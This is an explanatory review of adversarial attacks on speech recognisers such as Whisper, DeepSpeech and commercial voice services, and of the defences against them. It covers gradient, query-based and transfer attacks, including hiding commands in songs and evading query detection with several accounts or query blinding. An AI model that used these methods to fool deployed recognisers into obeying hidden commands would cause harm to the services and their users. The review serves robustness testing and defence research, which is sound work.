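The first test runs PGD separately on each recording, at SNRs of 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB. The second uses a universal perturbation, a single noise signal meant to work on any recording. To make it, Shah and colleagues go through a separate set of recordings one at a time. If the noise does not change enough characters in a recording's transcript, they adjust it with gradient steps until it does, clip it to the limit and move on. They stop when the noise works on a large enough share of the set, then add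 it unchanged to the test recordings. They consider this the more realistic attack because somebody could insert the noise into a transcription pipeline without knowing what people will say.

The table shows results for English. Parakeet and Canary are recognisers from Nvidia. The attack columns give the average rise in WER in percentage points. The column for ordinary disturbances is on a different scale, because Shah and colleagues give more weight to rises caused by disturbances that degrade the sound less.

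| Model | Ordinary disturbances (weighted) | Universal attack | Per-recording attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 13.0 | 6.2 | 53.6 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 15.0 | 10.9 | 69.1 |
| Canary 1B | 17.5 | 14.8 | 61.7 |
| Whisper base | 33.6 | 2.7 | 88.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.4 | 16.6 | 31.1 |

In Shah and colleagues' main comparison of nine English models, wav2vec 2.0 large did worst on ordinary disturbances but best under the per-recording attack. Whisper large did best on ordinary disturbances but lost more than 50 points under attack. Shah and colleagues conclude that the models most robust to natural noise are mediocre against adversarial noise. The two kinds of attack also rank the models differently, since Whisper base had the smallest rise in errors under the universal attack and the largest under the per-recording one.

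The ranking of individual models is less certain than the table suggests. In the 2024 preprint of *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah and colleagues give the per-recording results for each dataset. On LibriSpeech, the rise in WER was nearly the same for Whisper large (43.6 points) and wav2vec 2.0 large (44.3). The gap between them in the table comes entirely from a collection of TED talks, where the rises were 63.6 and 17.9 points. The table also compares Canary's result on LibriSpeech alone, 61.7, with averages over two datasets. Among smaller models, wav2vec 2.0 seems more robust, with a rise of 53.6 points on LibriSpeech against 96.7 for Whisper base, and Prescott and colleagues' results are consistent with this.

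That advantage does not make a model safe. Pizarro and colleagues attacked a CTC recogniser built on wav2vec 2.0 and got their target sentence from every recording. They needed more noise than for Whisper, with a segmental SNR of about 18 dB against 26 dB for the versions trained at the same numerical precision. PGD may also work less well on some architectures, in which case a better attack would narrow the gap.

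### Why nobody can share the test audio

Shah and colleagues publicly released most of their altered recordings but left out the adversarial ones, because each target model needs its own. The attack calculates each perturbation from the gradient for one particular set of weights. The same perturbation may do some damage to another recogniser, but an attacker with that recogniser's weights could find a worse one. A fixed set of adversarial recordings would therefore overstate the robustness of every model except the one used to produce it.

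Pizarro and colleagues found that adversarial audio can stop working when the model's number format changes, even if its weights stay the same. The format sets how a computer stores and multiplies the network's numbers. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, while FP16 and BF16 use 16. Changing the format hardly affected Whisper's WER on normal speech, which stayed at about 2%. But of 100 targeted recordings prepared on Whisper in FP32, 72 failed to produce the exact target in FP16 and 61 failed in BF16. This is probably because the attack makes the perturbation as quiet as possible, which leaves the target scoring only slightly higher than other transcripts, so small rounding differences can change the result. Untargeted perturbations would probably fail less often, since any wrong transcript counts as a success.

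A benchmark can therefore distribute the attack's code, but each user has to run it again for every model, which is slow. On a high-end graphics card, Olivier and Raj needed about two minutes per recording for PGD on Whisper medium and about 25 minutes for the targeted attack. At that speed, running PGD at a single noise level on all 2,620 recordings in the standard LibriSpeech test set would take about 87 hours, and the targeted attack would take about 45 days. This helps to explain why they tested PGD on only 75 recordings and the targeted attack on 17. The score also depends on how well each user runs the attack, which isn't a problem when everyone downloads the same noisy files.

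### Stronger attacks and attacks on defences

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) trace many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size. Large steps explore widely but overshoot, while small steps may never reach the best region. Their replacement, AutoPGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. The user only has to choose the number of iterations.

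The choice of loss can also make an attack fail. When a classifier is almost certain of the right answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD can't use it to find a better attack. This is a form of gradient masking. Croce and Hein combined two other attacks with two versions of AutoPGD, each using a different loss, and tested more than 50 image classifiers whose developers had presented them as robust. Nearly all had lower accuracy under attack than the developers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points.

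Testing a defence takes further care, because the attacker can compute gradients through the defence as well as the recogniser. Prescott and colleagues passed audio through a neural codec, which compresses speech by replacing its internal description with the nearest entries in a learned list. Under a cap of 0.001, this cut Whisper's WER from 38.5% to as little as 8.9%, but the attack ignored the codec. Choosing the nearest entry has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so an attacker who includes the codec needs an approximation. A common one computes gradients as if the codec left the audio unchanged. Even with a cap of 0.005, that attack raised the WER only to about 7%, which suggested excellent robustness. Prescott and colleagues then replaced the nearest entry with a weighted average of all the entries when computing gradients. The WER rose substantially, especially at the stronger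 compression settings, and much of the codec's apparent benefit disappeared.

Pizarro and colleagues proposed choosing the number format at random for each recording, since changing it disrupts so many attacks. This defence also failed when they simulated an attacker who knew about it and minimised the average loss over all three formats. Every attack succeeded, and on German recordings the averaging made the attacks only about one to two and a half decibels noisier.

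*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues, October 2026) combines these methods in a defence for large pretrained speech networks, which developers can adapt to many tasks. The tests covered keyword spotting, intent classification, speaker identification and emotion recognition, so the results do not measure transcription. Each network turns a recording into a point in a space that a simple classifier divides into regions, one for each label. The label cannot change if an attack moves the point by less than its distance to the nearest boundary. The defence first trains the network so that attacks move the point less, then adjusts the classifier so that points lie further from the boundaries.

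They tested the defence with four attacks at an SNR of 30 dB, each with 50 steps and two restarts. One was AutoPGD. Two targeted the defence, one by reducing the distance to the boundary and the other by moving the point as far as possible. The fourth shaped the noise to make it harder to hear. The table gives the defended accuracy of wav2vec 2.0 on two of the tasks.

| Attack | Intent classification | Speaker identification |
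|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 73.1% | 40.5% |
| Reducing the distance to the boundary | 68.3% | 42.2% |
| Moving the point | 84.6% | 51.8% |
| Harder-to-hear noise | 86.3% | 53.0% |
| All four | 66.7% | 37.7% |

In the last row, a recording counts as correct only if it survives every attack. Without the defence, these accuracies were 2.7% and 0.5%, so the improvement is large. But using AutoPGD alone would have overstated the defended accuracy on intent classification by 6.4 percentage points, and no single attack was the strongest on both tasks. Mousavi and colleagues also checked that more steps and restarts did not lower the accuracy further. The equivalent for transcription would be to run several attacks on each recording and keep the highest WER.

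## Attacks that rely on queries

An attacker without the weights cannot use backpropagation, but can alter the recording, submit it, and use the answer to choose the next alteration. The two main methods, evolutionary search and zeroth-order optimisation, both work best with score access. Yang and colleagues used both in their closed-model tests.

### Evolutionary search

*Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) describes an attack on a small network that sorts one-second clips into command words such as "yes", "no" and "stop" and returns a probability for each word. The attacker might, for example, want the network to label a recording of "yes" as "no".

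1. The attacker makes a population of copies of the clip and adds different random noise to some of the samples in each.
2. The attacker submits every copy. Its score is the probability that the network gives to "no".
3. The attacker picks pairs of parents at random, with a better chance for copies that scored well.
4. Each pair produces a child by crossover, which takes some samples from one parent and the rest from the other.
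5. Mutation occasionally adds fresh noise to a child. The children become the new population, and the attacker returns to step 2.

Crossover can combine useful noise from the start of one copy with useful noise from the end of another. Mutation adds new noise, without which the search would stall as the copies grow more alike.

Alzantot and colleagues tried to turn each of 500 clips into nine other words, for a total of 4,500 attacks. They allowed 500 generations per attack and succeeded in 87% of cases, with a median time of 37 seconds. The noise could change only the lowest eight of each sample's 16 bits, so no sample moved by more than about 0.8% of the maximum amplitude. When 23 volunteers labelled 1,500 of the successful clips, they chose the original word 89% of the time and the attacker's word 0.6% of the time.

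This was an easy target, though, because the network chose from a short list of words and labelled only about 90% of ordinary clips correctly. The 87% is weak evidence of how often the same method would produce a chosen sentence.

### Estimating the gradient

In zeroth-order optimisation, the attacker picks a random direction u, which says how to move every sample at once, and submits the recording with a small step h forwards and backwards along it:

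ĝ = [ (L(x + hu) − L(x − hu)) / 2h ] · u

The part in square brackets is the slope of the loss along u. Multiplying it by u gives ĝ, a rough estimate of the gradient. In a targeted attack, L is the loss on the chosen sentence, so the attacker changes the recording by a small step against ĝ to lower it, then repeats the process with a new u.

In an example signal with only three samples, the loss on the target is 5.00 and the true gradient, which the attacker doesn't know, is (3, −1, 2). The attacker picks the direction u = (1, −1, −1) and the step size h = 0.01. The forward query gives a loss of 5.02 and the backward query gives 4.98, so the slope along u is 0.04/0.02 = 2 and the gradient estimate is (2, −2, −2). The attacker moves against the estimate by changing the samples by −0.02, +0.02 and +0.02, and the loss falls to 4.96. The third sample moved the wrong way; an attacker with the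 weights would have moved it down, and the loss would have fallen to 4.88.

Averaging over more directions improves the estimate. The directions (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, −1) have slopes of 4, 0, 6 and 2, and the average of the four estimates is exactly (3, −1, 2). But this takes eight queries for three samples, while changing one sample at a time and comparing the loss with that of the original recording takes four.

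Both options are inefficient on real recordings. Taori and colleagues point out that the one-at-a-time method needs 80,000 queries for a single gradient estimate on a five-second clip. Using a single random direction takes only two queries, but a step in that direction typically changes the loss by only about 1/283 as much as a step of the same size along the true gradient. The number of queries is therefore the main constraint on a closed-model attack.

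### DeepSpeech with score access

Taori and colleagues combined evolutionary search and gradient estimation in an attack on DeepSpeech. The attack began with evolutionary search, scoring each copy of the audio by its CTC loss on the target phrase. Mutations became more frequent whenever the best score stopped improving, and the added noise stayed above 7 kHz, where people hear less well. Once the transcript was within two character edits of the target, the attack switched to gradient estimation, which is better suited to the last few precise changes. Each generation then tested 100 randomly chosen audio samples instead of all 80,000.

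They ran the attack on 100 Common Voice clips. Each target was a pair of words drawn at random from the 1,000 most common in English. After at most 3,000 generations, 35% of the transcripts matched the target exactly, up from 22% after 1,000, so the measured success rate depends on when the researcher stops the attack. The final transcripts differed from their targets by an average of 2.3 characters, so allowing more queries would probably have raised the success rate but added more noise.

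Taori and colleagues compare their 35% success rate with the 100% that Carlini and Wagner achieved on DeepSpeech using gradients. The gap in performance is wider than the difference between these rates, because Carlini and Wagner's targets were mostly longer than two words and their noise was much quieter. The correlation between the original and altered audio was 99.9% for the gradient attack and 94.6% for the query attack. If the noise is unrelated to the speech, these correspond to SNRs of about 27 dB and 9 dB.

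However, much of the gap came from the attack method rather than the lack of weights. Zheng and colleagues report that a later method, selective gradient estimation, reached 98% with the same kind of access. They say it took around 300,000 queries, while *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) lists about 100,000. Even the higher figure is no more than the number of queries Taori and colleagues used. The 35% from 2018 was therefore a very poor measure of DeepSpeech's robustness.

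### Scoring the transcript

An attacker who can see only the transcripts can calculate a substitute for the loss from the text. Khare, Aralikatte and Mani (2018), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization*, used the edit distance between the transcripts of the original and altered recordings, which an untargeted attack tries to increase. They also scored each altered recording on how similar it sounded to the original. Their search favoured altered recordings that no other beat on both measures, so they did not have to decide in advance how much noise to accept for one extra wrong word.

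Khare and colleagues started with 100 noisy copies of each recording and stopped after at most 50 generations, which implies thousands of queries per recording instead of hundreds of thousands. In the abstract, they report that the attack raised WER by up to 980%, based on increases from 0.5 to 5.4 for DeepSpeech and from 1.0 to 4.68 for Kaldi. These figures appear to be average numbers of wrong words per recording, not error rates, because they describe the same measure elsewhere as a distance in words. If so, the attack ruined almost the whole transcript, since the recordings seem to have been about five words long. The correlation between the original and altered audio was 0.98, which corresponds to an SNR of about 14 dB if the noise is unrelated to the speech.

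The targeted version was less precise. Its final transcripts differed from the target by one to two words on average, even though many targets were only a few words long. In one example, the recogniser returned "all of these shapes" when the target was "all of these". Edit distance is probably a poorer guide for a targeted attack, which starts with a transcript that may share no words with the target. Most new mistakes bring that transcript no closer to the target, whereas any new mistake helps an untargeted attack.

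*Decoding Deception* (Aravindhan G, Govindarajulu and Shah, 2025) tried zeroth-order optimisation using transcripts from Whisper. It converted each transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and replaced the loss with the similarity between the embeddings of the correct and current transcripts. The attack moved one randomly chosen input value up and down, compared the resulting similarities, and used the difference to take a step. Every attack reached a WER of at least 50%, the paper's threshold for success. In one case, "He knows them both" became "He lives in the gulf".

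But the SNR was only about 4 dB, so the noise had roughly 63% of the amplitude of the speech. Noise that loud causes many errors even if it is random. Olivier and Raj found that white noise at 0 dB raised the WER of the English-only Whisper base to 65%. Without a test of random noise at 4 dB, nobody can tell how much the search contributed. Aravindhan G and colleagues also ran a one-step gradient attack on Whisper tiny, the smallest version, and reached an average WER of 65% at about 15 dB, with roughly a twelfth of the noise energy. The embedding may be part of the problem. It turns text into numbers that can vary smoothly, but if a small change to the audio doesn't change the text, the embedding doesn't change either, and the estimated slope is zero.

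### Starting from a recording that already works

Occam, the transcript-only attack by Zheng and colleagues, avoids the flat region by starting with synthetic speech that says the target sentence. The service already transcribes this recording as the target. The attack then moves the recording towards the harmless original, keeping a change only if the transcript stays the same. Because it has a working recording from the start, it can use its queries to make the command harder to hear.

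The search begins by repeatedly halving the gap between the two recordings to find roughly where the transcript changes. It then makes random changes biased towards the original, varying their size across the signal and making them larger where earlier changes worked. Because tens of thousands of samples are too many to adjust together, the attack adjusts them one group at a time.

Zheng and colleagues attacked five commercial speech services in 2021, testing ten commands on each with 30,000 queries per recording, or 10,000 on Google's service. Every attack succeeded. The often-quoted average SNR of 14.23 dB includes services that identify speakers. For speech recognition alone, the average was 14.37 dB, and averages for individual services ranged from 10.7 to 17.8 dB.

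The 100% success rate is almost no use for judging the services, because the five other transcript-only attacks that Zheng and colleagues ran for comparison also succeeded every time. The attacks differed in the noise they added.

| Attack | Success rate | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Occam | 100% | 14.4 dB |
| Boundary attack | 100% | 8.5 dB |
| Evolutionary attack | 100% | 7.1 dB |
| Differential evolution | 100% | 6.4 dB |
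| HopSkipJump | 100% | 6.3 dB |
| Opt-attack | 100% | 6.2 dB |
| Devil's Whisper | 54% | 9.2 dB |

Devil's Whisper, which relies on a substitute model, is the only one of these attacks that failed on some recordings. The others could stop after a handful of queries and still have a 100% success rate, but anyone could hear the command in the audio. A robustness test based on this kind of attack therefore has to report either the SNR reached within a fixed query budget or the share of recordings that reach a fixed SNR.

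At an SNR of 14.4 dB, the perturbation's amplitude is about 19% of the original audio's. Olivier and Raj's gradient attacks on Whisper produced a chosen sentence at average SNRs of 27 to 41 dB, though on different recognisers and with fewer guarantees of success. Occam showed that hiding confidence scores does not stop targeted attacks, but its recordings were far noisier than those that gradient attacks can produce.

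### Measuring the distance to an error

The attack in *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition*, called NP-Attack, is untargeted and gets a smoothly varying number out of transcripts in another way. For a direction θ, it measures how far the recording can move before the transcript changes:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ t

Here t is the original transcript. Each query shows only whether the transcript has changed, but several queries together locate the noise level at which it changes. Suppose the attacker increases the noise in steps of 0.01 and the transcript first changes at the fourth step. The boundary then lies between 0.03 and 0.04, and five more queries, each halving the interval, find it to within about 0.0003. These nine queries give the noise level at the boundary for one direction. This level varies gradually as the direction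 changes, so the attacker can look for directions in which it is small.

NP-Attack reduces the number of queries by training a small neural network on the directions already measured to predict g(θ). The attacker has this network's weights, so they can use gradient steps to find promising directions without querying the recogniser. The attacker then measures the best candidates on the real recogniser, adds the results to the training data and repeats. This predictor is much simpler to train than a surrogate recogniser because it outputs one distance instead of a transcript.

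The tests used 100 LibriSpeech recordings of five to ten words and a recogniser with a normal WER of 2.46%. With 5,000 queries per recording, NP-Attack needed an average peak perturbation of 0.028, the same as an earlier method called SignOpt and less than half the 0.064 that a form of Bayesian optimisation needed. Its main advantage was that it reached high success rates in fewer queries than either. The paper's SNR of 29.4 dB is based on the peaks of the speech and the noise, so it can't be compared with Occam's 14.4 dB.

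With a cap of 0.1, roughly 100 queries were enough. That cap is very loose, since noise held at 0.1 throughout would be as loud as speech with an average level of 0.1. A single wrong word also counted as a success. When the researchers required a higher WER under a cap of 0.05, the success rate fell even with 5,000 queries. The figure of 100 queries does not conflict with Occam's 30,000, because causing one wrong word with loud noise is a very different problem from producing an exact command.

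### Searching through synthetic speech

All of these attacks adjust a waveform with tens of thousands of samples. Some newer attacks instead adjust the internal values of a text-to-speech model. These values are far fewer than the samples, and changing them alters how the words sound rather than adding hiss.

*ALIF* describes an attack of the same name that starts with synthetic speech saying the target command and distorts it until people can no longer understand it. The attacker has the text-to-speech model's weights and uses its gradients to find the distortion, querying the service only to check whether it still recognises the command. With its best settings, the attack succeeded in 46 of 48 cases (95.8%), covering 12 phrases on four commercial services, and used an average of about 35 queries per audio sample. A version that made only one query, at the end, succeeded about a third of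 the time.

The figure of 35 may understate the number of queries needed, because the researchers made ten samples for each phrase and kept the best. A successful phrase may have taken around 350 queries. It is also unclear how well the distortion worked. Twenty volunteers transcribed the samples with a WER of 80%, but the WER for the five native English speakers was 55%, and several of the paper's reviewers found the samples easy to understand.

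More importantly, ALIF doesn't measure the same kind of robustness. The audio contains the command, so a recogniser that transcribes it has arguably done its job well under difficult conditions. Of the five services the researchers tested with ordinary noise, Amazon's was fairly robust and relatively easy to attack, while Google's was the least robust and they could not make high-quality attack samples for it. They suggest that recognisers which handle noise better may be more vulnerable to ALIF, in which case improving how a recogniser handles noise would worsen its score on this test.

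*Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) uses synthetic speech to look for real mistakes. Its method, GATAS, gives each phoneme (a basic speech sound) a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 leaves the phoneme sounding normal, and a weight of 1 replaces the model's internal description of it with random values. An evolutionary search adjusts these weights, of which a short sentence has perhaps a few dozen. The search scores each version on sound quality and on how many of the content words still appear in Whisper's transcript. If Whisper transcribes "turn on the light" as "turn on the night", one of the two content words, "turn", still appears.

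GATAS succeeded on 98% of sentences using only transcripts. The same search applied directly to the waveform succeeded on 99%, but only by badly degrading the audio. Listeners rated the technical quality of the GATAS recordings 4.81 on average, compared with 4.92 for unaltered synthetic speech. SMACK, an older attack that alters rhythm and intonation, succeeded every time but needed nearly 17 times as many queries to Whisper as GATAS.

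PGD, with full access to the weights, also succeeded every time. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues conclude that the choice of what to alter matters more than access to the model's internals. Their results support this for finding natural-sounding speech that Whisper gets wrong. The results don't show that gradients add little in general, because PGD could not have scored above 100%. A test with less permitted noise, or with a chosen target sentence, might have shown a difference between the two attacks. GATAS produces new speech instead of altering an existing recording, so it can't be used to measure WER at a fixed SNR.

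### What the queries cost

According to *ALIF*, 300,000 queries to Google's speech service cost about $1,200, or 0.4 cents each. The table applies that price to each attack.

| Attack | What counts as success | Queries per recording | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | Exact two-word phrase | 300,000 | $1,200 |
| Occam | Exact command | 30,000 | $120 |
| NP-Attack | Any change to the transcript | 5,000 | $20 |
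| ALIF | Distorted command still recognised | 35 per sample, ten samples | $1.40 |

The first row is hypothetical because the attack needs probabilities that commercial services do not return. None of these sums would deter a determined criminal who wanted to make one valuable recording, but they matter more to researchers. Running Occam at 30,000 queries on each of the 2,620 recordings in the standard LibriSpeech test set would take nearly 79 million queries and cost about $314,000, which helps explain why Zheng and colleagues used ten recordings per service. With ten recordings, one failure would have changed the success rate by ten percentage points.

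Testing a local model avoids the fee but still takes computing time. At a tenth of a second per query, 30,000 queries take 50 minutes for each recording, about twice as long as Olivier and Raj's targeted gradient attack on Whisper medium.

### Limiting and detecting queries

A provider can make attacks harder without changing the recogniser, most simply by limiting how many queries a customer may send. A limit of 1,000 a day would stretch Occam's 30,000 queries to a month and Taori and colleagues' 300,000 to most of a year, although an attacker with several accounts would be faster. The provider might also update the model before a slow search finishes. ALIF retested its successful recordings after three months and found that all of them still worked on Amazon's service but only 74% did on iFlytek's.

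A provider can also look for signs of an attack in the queries it receives. Ordinary customers send unrelated recordings, while most query-based attacks send thousands of slightly different versions of the same one. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced defences that store past queries and check for this pattern. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise similar inputs and found that it easily detected the leading attacks of the time. They also developed query blinding, a counter-strategy that disguises the queries so that they no longer resemble one another.

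*Towards the Universal Defense for Query-Based Audio Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to speech. Its system reduces each recording to an audio fingerprint, a summary of the strongest frequencies and when they occur. Small amounts of noise hardly affect the fingerprint, so the altered versions of a recording submitted during an attack have nearly identical fingerprints. The system compares each new fingerprint with those of recent queries and raises an alarm if the weighted average similarity passes a threshold. Its detection rate averaged more than 90% across four attacks.

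Guo and colleagues then tried to evade the system by adding random noise to disrupt the fingerprints. This did not work, and a moderate amount of noise even made detection easier. Mixing in unrelated "fake" queries also failed. These are sensible first tests, but an attacker who knows the system's memory length could get around it, for instance by spreading the real queries over many accounts or a longer period. A memory shared by all customers would catch more of these attacks, but it would need to be far larger.

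False alarms may be the bigger obstacle. Guo and colleagues say developers usually set the threshold so that no more than 10% of normal training data triggers it. On a service that handles a million recordings a day, a 10% rate would mean 100,000 false alarms daily. Some honest customers, such as a call centre whose recordings all open with the same greeting, also send very similar audio.

Detection works best against the attacks that need the most queries. It has much less evidence to use against ALIF's one-query version, and none against attacks that prepare the audio entirely on another model. It also protects only the service and leaves the recogniser itself as easy to fool as before. If the same model is available for download, or its weights leak, an attacker can query a copy as often as they like without being detected. A closed-model score that depends on query detection therefore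 applies only while the provider controls every copy of the model.

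## Attacks prepared on a different model

An attacker who cannot get a recogniser's weights can download another recogniser, called a surrogate, and compute gradients on that. They use PGD or the Carlini and Wagner attack to prepare audio that fools the surrogate, then submit it to the target. If the audio fools the target too, the attack has transferred. This is a closed-model attack because the target's weights stay hidden, but the attacker uses open-model methods on the surrogate and may not need to query the target while preparing the audio.

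How well an attack transfers depends on how similar the two models' gradients are. In the earlier example of a recording with 80,000 equally sensitive samples, an attack using the target's own gradient raised the loss by about 80,000εg, while random noise typically changed it by 283εg. If the surrogate's gradient gives the right direction for the target at 51% of the samples and the wrong one at 49%, the target's loss rises by 2% of the maximum, or about 1,600εg, which is nearly six times the typical change from random noise. If the surrogate's gradient is right at 60% of the samples, the loss rises by 16,000εg. A closed-model score from a transfer attack can therefore lie anywhere between the score for random noise and the open-model score, depending on the surrogate.

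### Copies of the same recogniser

Early results suggested that targeted attacks on speech would hardly ever transfer. Abdullah and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. They took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and ran the Carlini and Wagner attack with 11 target phrases, such as "open the door". This produced 17,243 adversarial recordings, some with quiet perturbations and some with louder ones that the surrogate transcribed more confidently. None produced its target phrase on another copy, even among that copy's ten most probable transcripts.

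Another nine copies, this time trained from the same seed, gave the same result. Graphics cards do not always carry out calculations in the same order, and the rounding differences accumulate during training, so the copies still ended up with different weights. Abdullah and colleagues also tried PGD, letting it change each sample by up to 5% and keeping only recordings that the surrogate transcribed with more than 90% confidence. None of these 239,968 recordings transferred either.

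Some attacks did transfer when the target was a close alternative to the best transcript. If the best transcript was "Mary had a little lamb", for example, the second choice might be "Mary belittled a lamb". With the second choice as the target, 6.5% of the quiet recordings and 40% of the louder ones transferred. For the third choice, the rates were 3% and 31%. The louder recordings probably did better because they pushed the surrogate well past the point at which its transcript changed, so they could tolerate larger differences between models.

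These experiments counted only exact matches with the attacker's phrase. A recording that failed to make another copy write "open the door" may still have ruined the transcript, so the zeros don't measure how well untargeted attacks work. Abdullah and colleagues noted a possible exception, an earlier attack prepared on Kaldi that had worked on iFlytek's recogniser but not on DeepSpeech. They suspected that iFlytek had fine-tuned the same public Kaldi model.

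### Models with shared pretraining

Olivier and Raj tested whether attacks transfer between several kinds of recogniser, using untargeted PGD at an SNR of 25 dB and the targeted Carlini and Wagner attack. Some of the models were trained only on transcribed speech. Others were versions of wav2vec 2.0, which is first trained on speech without transcripts by matching its representation of each moment to the surrounding context. These versions were then fine-tuned on 100 or 960 hours of transcribed speech from LibriSpeech.

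In the table, an attack transferred well if its untargeted WER is high or its targeted WER (measured against the attacker's sentence) is low. "Recurrent" models process the audio step by step, while Transformers can relate distant parts of it directly.

| Prepared on | Tested on | Normal WER | Untargeted WER | Targeted WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent CTC | Recurrent encoder-decoder | 5.0% | 121% | 85.8% |
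| Transformer CTC | Recurrent encoder-decoder | 5.0% | 14.1% | 95.8% |
| Recurrent CTC | Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.1% | 34.3% | 108% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 6.3% | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.5% | 84.4% | 61.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large | 2.9% | 45.9% | 91.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.5% | 37.5% | 62.7% |

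Targeted attacks barely transferred between the models trained only on transcribed speech, even between the first pair, which share an encoder (the part of the network that processes the sound). Between the two base versions of wav2vec 2.0, about half the attacker's sentence appeared in the transcript, which is far too little for a reliable voice command. Olivier and Raj do not report how many transcripts matched the target exactly. Untargeted attacks transferred better.

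The obvious explanation is that both base versions started from the same pretrained weights and fine-tuning changed them only modestly. Olivier and Raj tested this with an attack that uses no transcript. It looks for a small perturbation that moves the pretrained network's internal description of the sound, c, as far as possible:

maximise ‖c(x + δ) − c(x)‖² while ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

At an SNR of 20 dB, the attack raised the WER to 82% and 96% on the two models fine-tuned from that network. On wav2vec 2.0 large, which had different starting weights, the WER reached only 10%.

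Shared weights cannot fully explain the transfer, because targeted attacks prepared on wav2vec 2.0 large partly transferred to the base version, which has different weights. The method of pretraining may lead networks to rely on similar features of the sound, including ones that people hardly notice. Shared training data alone does not seem to explain it, since the models without pretraining had also learned from the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech. Still, seven pairs of models are too few to separate these causes cleanly.

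### Fine-tuned models and a defence

Nafez and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer from a public recogniser to private versions fine-tuned from it. They fine-tuned four public models, including two versions of Whisper, on about 30 hours of speech in each of three languages: Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They prepared untargeted perturbations on the public versions, without querying the private ones. These perturbations raised the private models' average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%. The average WER on the public models under the same attack was about 136%, so the attack was weaker against the private models but still highly effective.

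More fine-tuning made little difference. When Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech, the WER under attack was still around 82%, only four or five percentage points lower than after 30 hours.

Their defence, TransferBreaker, adds adversarial recordings to the fine-tuning data. The usual version of this method, adversarial fine-tuning, attacks the private model as it learns. TransferBreaker instead picks one of two perturbations at random each time. One comes from the fixed public model, as a real attacker's would. The other uses gradients from both models, starting with the public model's and gradually giving more weight to the private model's until the two count equally. Training then minimises

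L(f(x), y) + 4 · L(f(x + δ), y) + 2.5 · ‖h(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖² / d

The first two terms are the losses on the normal and altered recordings. In the third, h is the private model's internal description of the sound, h_b is the public model's, and d is how many numbers each contains. This term increases the loss when the attack moves the private model's description away from the public model's description of the clean recording.

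| Training | Normal WER | WER under attack from the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Usual adversarial fine-tuning | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

The 27.8% applies to an attacker who does not know about the defence. Nafez and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows about it and runs TransferBreaker on their own data to make a better surrogate. Across the six combinations of model and language in this test, this attack produced an average WER of about 43%, compared with 24% for the ordinary attack and 16% on normal speech.

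Training only on perturbations from the public model is a simpler defence than TransferBreaker, and it did slightly better against the ordinary attack, with an average WER of 23%. It did much worse against the informed attacker, at 57%, so a developer who used only the weaker public-model test would have picked the wrong defence.

### Commands for commercial services

An attacker usually doesn't know which model, if any, a commercial service started from. *Devil’s Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this by combining a public Kaldi model with a small substitute trained to imitate the target.

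The researchers used synthetic voices to say ten commands for each target, then varied the speed and added noise. They sent about 1,500 queries to the target's online service to find which versions it still transcribed correctly and with high confidence. They trained the substitute on those versions and a few hours of public speech. The attack hid each command in a song by optimising the audio on the Kaldi model, then on the substitute, then on the Kaldi model again. It occasionally tested the result on the service, and more often once some of the command's words appeared in the transcript.

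Recordings prepared on the Kaldi model alone worked over the air for 26% of 50 commands, and adding the substitute raised this to 98%. The substitute did not do well alone either. In small tests on one of Google's models, recordings prepared on a substitute trained with about 5,100 queries worked for one command in four, as did recordings prepared on a pair of models that had not been trained to imitate Google's.

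The 98% figure is generous because a command counted as a success if at least one recording worked, and a recording worked if the device obeyed it at least twice in up to 30 plays. The average SNR was only 8 to 12 dB, depending on the device. Chen and colleagues also found that recordings that had fooled Apple's Siri in January 2019 no longer did so in July, so a transfer result can go out of date within months.

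ZQ-Attack, described in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, does not query the target system at all. It uses four public Nvidia models as surrogates, two based on Transformers and two on convolutional networks, which are better than Transformers at picking up local patterns. The attack has two main stages.

1. The attacker mixes synthetic speech of the command into a song, and searches for the position and lowest volume at which all four surrogates still transcribe the mixture as the command.
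2. The attacker refines this quiet speech with gradients from the surrogates in turn, shuffling their order at each round. Each surrogate also takes account of the changes made for those before it. Louder parts of the song may hide larger changes.

ZQ-Attack succeeded for all ten commands on services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI, at an average SNR of 21.9 dB. In the same test, Occam also succeeded every time, but at 12.5 dB and with 30,000 queries, while the Carlini and Wagner attack, prepared on another model, failed every time. ZQ-Attack also worked for every command on 16 open-source recognisers, at an average of 19.7 dB, and over the air on Siri and Alexa, at 15.8 dB.

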